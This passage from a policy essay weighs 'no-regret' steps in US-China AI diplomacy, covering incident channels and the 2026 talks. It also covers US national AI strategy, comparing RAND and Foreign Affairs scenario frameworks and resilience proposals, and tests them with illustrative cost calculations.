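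Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward", but suggests building it through small steps much like Kahl's, such as exchanging safety practices in less sensitive areas. Kahl's list would be of little use if trust had to come first, since he wrote it for states that lack trust.

Xiao is more explicit about working without trust in her later article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She warns that a government could mistake a false alarm or an unintended cyberattack by an AI system for a deliberate act, and might have little time to find out. She proposes that agencies on each side name emergency contacts for AI incidents as a first confidence-building measure, a step rival states take to reduce misunderstandings and accidents.

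### Would Beijing exploit an agreement?

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), arguing that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American law would make the United States comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. They also argue that China, which is behind in advanced models and chips, would gain from rules that slow everyone down. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They would rather deny China the chips and equipment it needs.

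Their argument is strongest against limits on AI capabilities, and Kahl's list contains none. An incident taxonomy, for example, doesn't slow anyone down. But the objection about cheating does apply to his pledges on human authorisation and nuclear command, which bind only a state that keeps its word. It also applies to exchanging testing documents, because a state that cheats could learn from the other side's.

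Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, argue for talks in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They accept that China has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. But they think talks could be used to deliver firm warnings and to work out in advance how to handle incidents such as a collision between the two countries' autonomous drone ships. They add that if China withdraws or grandstands, it will look uncooperative while the United States looks responsible.

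This is close to a claim that talks are no-regret for the United States, because the country gains something even if they fail. That is plausible as long as the United States does not have to give anything up to get them.

### The price of talks

Kahl's own account suggests that China does ask for concessions in return for dialogue. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) discussed the Biden administration's repeated attempts to start talks about AI. Kahl's impression was that Beijing regarded dialogue as a favour to the United States. It would discuss AI and strategic stability if Washington lifted its export controls, or AI and nuclear security if Washington promised never to use nuclear weapons first. He recommended asking the officials who had been in the room.

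The value of any such concession has to be subtracted from the value of the measure. If an incident channel is worth 2 to the United States, and it gives up export controls worth 10 to get the channel, it ends up 8 worse off even if China answers every call. The same channel could be no-regret if the United States conceded nothing for it.

Kahl cites one meaningful result from those years, a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He says getting China to agree took years, and he understands that Xi did so partly as a favour to the departing president. Kahl was not yet convinced that China took the question seriously.

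Neither side loses much if the other breaks the statement, because a state has good reasons of its own not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. For the same reason, the statement probably changed little in practice. Pledges between rivals are easiest to call no-regret when they require little beyond what each side would have done anyway.

Both countries have also shown how easily talks can lapse. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, recalls that China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A realistic set of scenarios therefore includes one in which the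 United States abandons talks.

### The talks of 2026

Official contact resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted that trade negotiators now handled most of the coordination on AI. These negotiators have a relatively stable channel and meet relatively often, but the analysis expected the AI talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. That would make it easier for either side to demand concessions in return for safety measures. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations.

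Xi visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of outcomes, includes a standing AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list does not cover notice of AI exercises or interference with nuclear command.

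The incident channel resembles Kahl's fifth proposal, but it lacked the definitions that his first two would supply. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Without an agreed threshold, a state that stays silent after an accident can say that the accident wasn't serious enough to report.

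In November, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to Kahl's third proposal, although he had military systems in mind.

After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported that the Commerce Department had moved earlier that week to tighten China's access to advanced chips. At least on this occasion, China had not made its agreement conditional on easier access to chips.

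The understanding covers far more than the nuclear decisions addressed in 2024 or the routine encounters on Kahl's list, but it is vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Sun's objection therefore applies in full, since a commander who approves a machine's plan without reading it is still involved. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

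## No-regret steps in US national AI strategy

Many of a country's choices about AI, such as whether to retrain workers or where to sell its chips, depend on what it wants from AI rather than on a rival keeping a promise. Americans disagree about what they want from AI and about where the technology is going. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a report for the research institute RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) set out six possible strategies and close with several steps that they call no-regret.

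### A technology plan and a national strategy

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which the White House (2025) described as a list of goals "for near-term execution by the Federal government" and a roadmap to victory in the AI race. Mazarr and Agachi accept that the United States needs such steps to keep its technological advantages. But they expect AI to change businesses, schools, government and the armed forces, possibly over a longer period than enthusiasts claim. They think a plan centred on the technology does not fully address that change.

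Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, ChatGPT's summary of the RAND report, lists nine difficulties in making a national strategy, though its wording may differ from RAND's. Two concern aims. Goals such as "dignity" and "shared prosperity" are vague and contested, and the country has to decide what kind of society it wants. Four concern the future. AI progress could plateau or explode, radical social changes are possible, alliances are shifting, and AI is developing alongside biotechnology, robotics and quantum computing. Two concern the government's means. Private companies build most AI, and agencies are short of expertise, money and speed. The last is that success depends on how well a society adapts as well as on its models.

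The same summary gives the six strategies and their risks.

| Strategy | Aim | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Technology leadership | Keep the United States ahead in advanced models, chips and computing power | Open models spread and erode the lead |
| Domestic diffusion | Gain an advantage by using AI in every sector, more than by inventing it | Job losses, hesitant agencies or safety failures slow adoption |
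| Global network | Make American chips, cloud services and data centres indispensable abroad | Foreign backlash and subsidised Chinese alternatives |
| Domestic safety | Reduce catastrophic risk through licensing, safety institutions and rapid response | Innovation slows while other countries ignore American rules |
| Benefits for Americans | Improve jobs, health care and education | Inequality and distrust |
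| Benefits for the world | Help solve global problems such as disease and climate change | Tight budgets and Chinese competition for partners |

### Would every strategy accept the same steps?

Mazarr and Agachi present their no-regret steps as the first foundations of a comprehensive strategy. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As lists five recommendations for American policymakers and does not label any of them no-regret, but they might qualify. The objections in this table are inferences from the aims of the six strategies.

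| Recommendation | Likely objections | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent national centre for AI strategy | None | Agencies ignore its work |
| Safety institutions that can enforce rules and respond to incidents | Technology leadership, if enforcement delays new models | Preventable accidents keep happening |
| Heavy investment in adoption, retraining and modernising government | Technology leadership, which competes for the money, and domestic safety, if adoption outruns testing | Agencies buy systems that their staff don't use |
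| Infrastructure partnerships with allies and emerging nations | Technology leadership, if chips or models leak to rivals, and benefits for Americans, if the money is needed at home | Partners buy Chinese systems anyway |
| Treating AI as a change in society and not a technology race | Technology leadership | Hard to specify |

Only the strategy centre raises no objections, and it requires very little of anyone. The safety recommendation would be more widely acceptable if the government separated enforcement from accident response. Supporters of technology leadership may resist enforcement, but a serious accident would damage all six aims, so supporters of every strategy have a reason to want a team that can respond to one.

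Most of these recommendations are too general to fail as written. "Robust safety institutions" could mean a dozen advisers or an agency with the power to shut down a data centre. A requirement to have investigators on site within two days of a serious incident is specific enough to fail, but it could also lead to arguments about who pays and who has to let the investigators in. Another list of Mazarr's recommendations, in RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, is also too general. It includes building "public-sector AI competence", which nobody would oppose unless the money came out of an agency's existing budget.

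A step that suits every strategy can still turn out badly in some futures. The six strategies have different goals, but all rest on the expectation that AI will matter a great deal, because Mazarr and Agachi start from the premise that the United States is on the cusp of a transformation. Suppose a programme to train workers in AI costs 3 and yields 10 if the transformation comes. It could fit all six strategies, and the country would still lose 3 if AI stalled and the training proved useless. A full test would check each step against every strategy in every future, which with three futures means 18 checks per step instead of six.

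Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, come closer to testing across futures. They want national security leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about the technology, to prepare for disruption. They add that some ideas that now seem unnecessary will look urgent and obvious in hindsight. That is probably true, but only of ideas that fit the crisis that actually comes. The others may turn out to have been a waste, and nobody can yet tell which they are.

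Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is more explicit about what makes a measure low-regret. It argues that the United States should be able to slow the automation of AI research, but leaves open whether slowing it would do more good than harm. It therefore sets five criteria for any intervention. One is that the intervention should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, which gives readers a basis for rejecting a proposal. Under these criteria, whether a policy is low-regret depends on its design, including how many companies it covers.

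### Eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe the futures in more detail in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

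Several popular policies would be right in some scenarios and wrong in others. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it, the essay favors tightening export controls as far as the government can enforce them, and it considers a new Manhattan Project. If AI levels off and is easy to copy, export controls do less good and could hurt efforts to spread American AI systems abroad. Secrecy also loses its value, and the United States might do better to release safe versions of its models openly.

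Sullivan and Feldman think computing power, energy, basic research, skilled people, manufacturing, risk management, the spread of American systems and cooperation with allies are priorities in most of the worlds they consider. These are mostly goals, and a government still has to choose how to reach them. Energy offers better candidates for no-regret steps than computing power does. Power lines would be useful even if AI levelled off, because homes and factories also need electricity, but a data centre built for one enormous training run could then be a poor investment.

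The essay recommends that officials pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then ask what would limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds. It also recommends identifying which policies work in several worlds, which can be reversed, and which would do harm if the officials' guess proved wrong. Much of this resembles Hallegatte's advice. But picking a most likely world requires officials to agree on probabilities, which deep uncertainty rules out, and officials who pick different worlds may end up with different plans.

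The matrix also leaves out whether superintelligence would be safe. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding that question if superintelligence comes within reach. Adding it now would split each of the four superintelligence worlds in two, for a total of twelve worlds. The answer would matter most for spending on the race, which could secure a lasting advantage if superintelligence is safe but hasten a disaster if it isn't.

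Policy can also change which scenario occurs. The essay acknowledges that export controls make copying harder, and predicts that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first. A US crash programme, for instance, might seem sensible if China is racing, but could itself cause China to race.

### The case for resilience

Hardening society against accidents and attacks should be useful in more of these worlds. Jackson (2026) argues in another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, that hardening could also decide who gains most from AI. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in a complex system with little slack, whatever its safety devices, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresees. Jackson expects AI agents to cause more of these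 accidents. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

Jackson describes four scenarios in which AI brings large benefits and only the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption vary. The scenarios range from small, mostly local incidents to incidents that spread across borders and cost far more than AI is worth, though without threatening human extinction. In his illustration, one country gets advanced AI first and another gets it later, but the second country's costs are 5 percent lower. If costs are close to benefits, that difference is enough to leave the second country better off than the first in the long run.

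Jackson's illustration gives no amounts for the scenarios and omits the price of resilience. As an invented example, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and a 5 percent cut in costs requires spending 2 a year.

| Scenario | Yearly costs from AI | Saved by a 5 percent cut | Left after paying 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Significant net benefit | 20 | 1 | −1 |
| Small net benefit | 90 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
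| Small net cost | 103 | 5.15 | 3.15 |
| Significant net cost | 200 | 10 | 8 |

On these numbers, resilience is low-regret because it wastes only 1 a year in the best scenario and pays for itself in the other three. It would also waste money if AI stalled, but Jackson's scenarios exclude that possibility because they assume large benefits.

The same calculation works for the race. If the winner gains w a year and the runner-up gains r a year but starts T years late, their totals are equal after t years, when wt = r(t − T), or t = rT/(r − w). In the small-net-benefit scenario, the winner gains 10 a year and the runner-up gains 12.5 after paying for resilience, so a runner-up that starts two years late catches up after 10 years. In the significant-net-benefit scenario, the runner-up gains 79 a year to the winner's 80 and never catches up. Jackson's claim that a modest advantage can reverse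 the result therefore holds only where AI's costs are high.

Jackson proposes specific measures for resilience. A company could cap the number of orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces a few unwanted parts instead of thousands. A data centre could set up a way to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else. Operators of power and water systems could keep a way to run them without AI, although he concedes that this costs money and may be less efficient. Better cybersecurity comes closest to no-regret, because ordinary criminals would keep attacking companies even if AI stopped improving.

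Companies may still underinvest in it. Jackson recalls a worry in the years after the September 11, 2001 attacks that businesses would not pay for protection if damage could spread to them from a careless neighbour. This is a plausible explanation of why nobody has finished this step, and many supposed no-regret steps lack one.

### Where the resilience plans conflict

Mazarr's plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also centres on resilience. He is responding to mutual assured AI malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no clear point at which to attack, so each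 side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

Mazarr would instead have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure and society. He bases this on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one country control over the rest. The promise depends on that forecast, because if superintelligence came suddenly, keeping the promise could mean the United States missed its last chance to stop a rival. Much of the work to protect infrastructure and society doesn't depend on it, since measures such as stronger cyber defences would be of some use even then.

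Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, try not to rely on a forecast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes", and to keep as many long-term options as possible, an aim they share with *Radical Optionality*. Their strategy would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the AGI race or slowing it down.

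All these authors favour protecting AI infrastructure or society, and even Sullivan and Feldman make resilience the main task in the world where superintelligence spreads quickly. This is the best-supported recommendation in the group, though most of its supporters published through RAND and may share assumptions. They disagree about what a country should do once it gets ahead. Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington consider stopping others from reaching superintelligence, whereas Mazarr's promise would rule out doing so by attack. Sullivan and Feldman's crash programme for the most dangerous race is also hard to reconcile with Frelinger and Mueller's advice to put avoiding disaster before winning. Military countermeasures could worsen the security dilemma between the two countries.

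### Looking for failures with a model

These recommendations rest on expert judgement. Experts can take account of politics and of events that nobody knows how to model, but they can examine only a few futures closely. Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, uses a computer to examine thousands of them. Analysts simulate a proposed policy under many combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the policy and test it again.

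In a small example, the resilience programme costs 2 a year and is expected to cut AI's yearly costs by 5 percent. The computer could try every cut from 0 to 10 percent and every level of costs from 0 to 200. The programme loses money whenever the cut multiplied by the costs is less than 2, so a 5 percent cut loses money if costs are below 40. Suppose the government starts with only the cheapest measures, which cost 0.5 a year and cut costs by 2 percent. It adds the rest, at 1.5 a year for a further 3 percentage points, only if AI's yearly costs pass 50. If the measures work as expected, the largest possible yearly loss falls from 2 to 0.5.

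Running the revised policy would reveal a different weakness. If costs jumped from 20 to 200, the government would forgo 4.5 for every year it took to put the remaining measures in place. Buying everything at once would avoid that loss but cost 0.9 more in a year without a jump. If those were the only two possibilities for the coming year, buying everything would be better whenever the chance of a jump was above about 17 percent. Because the method leaves probabilities until the end, officials would only have to agree on whether the chance was above or below that figure.

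Sullivan and Feldman propose something similar for AI, without the simulation. The National Security Council would test policies against the eight worlds, intelligence agencies would watch for signs of which world was emerging, and the government would keep a plan ready for each. Jackson offers a preliminary numerical model, but his illustration compares a single 5 percent advantage in two scenarios and holds costs constant over time. Neither proposal searches for combinations of assumptions under which a recommended policy would fail.

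One objection is that any such model of AI would rest on guesses. Water planners can test a river model against decades of measurements, but nobody has a comparable record of how an incident-reporting rule affects the damage from advanced AI. Running thousands of simulations could make the guesses look like evidence. Supporters of the method reply that they use models to find a policy's weaknesses, not to predict its results. An analyst who doesn't know whether a programme will cut costs by 1 percent or 10 can run the model with both figures and learn which one the policy depends on. Experts who make the same recommendation without a model are also guessing, and their guesses are harder to inspect.

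That reply works for numbers that the analyst knows to vary, but less well for effects missing from the model. In the resilience example, the programme can never lose more than its price, because the model leaves out any Chinese response to it. If hardening American data centres led China to expand its own programme, more runs would not reveal this unless someone had first thought of the possibility and added it to the model.
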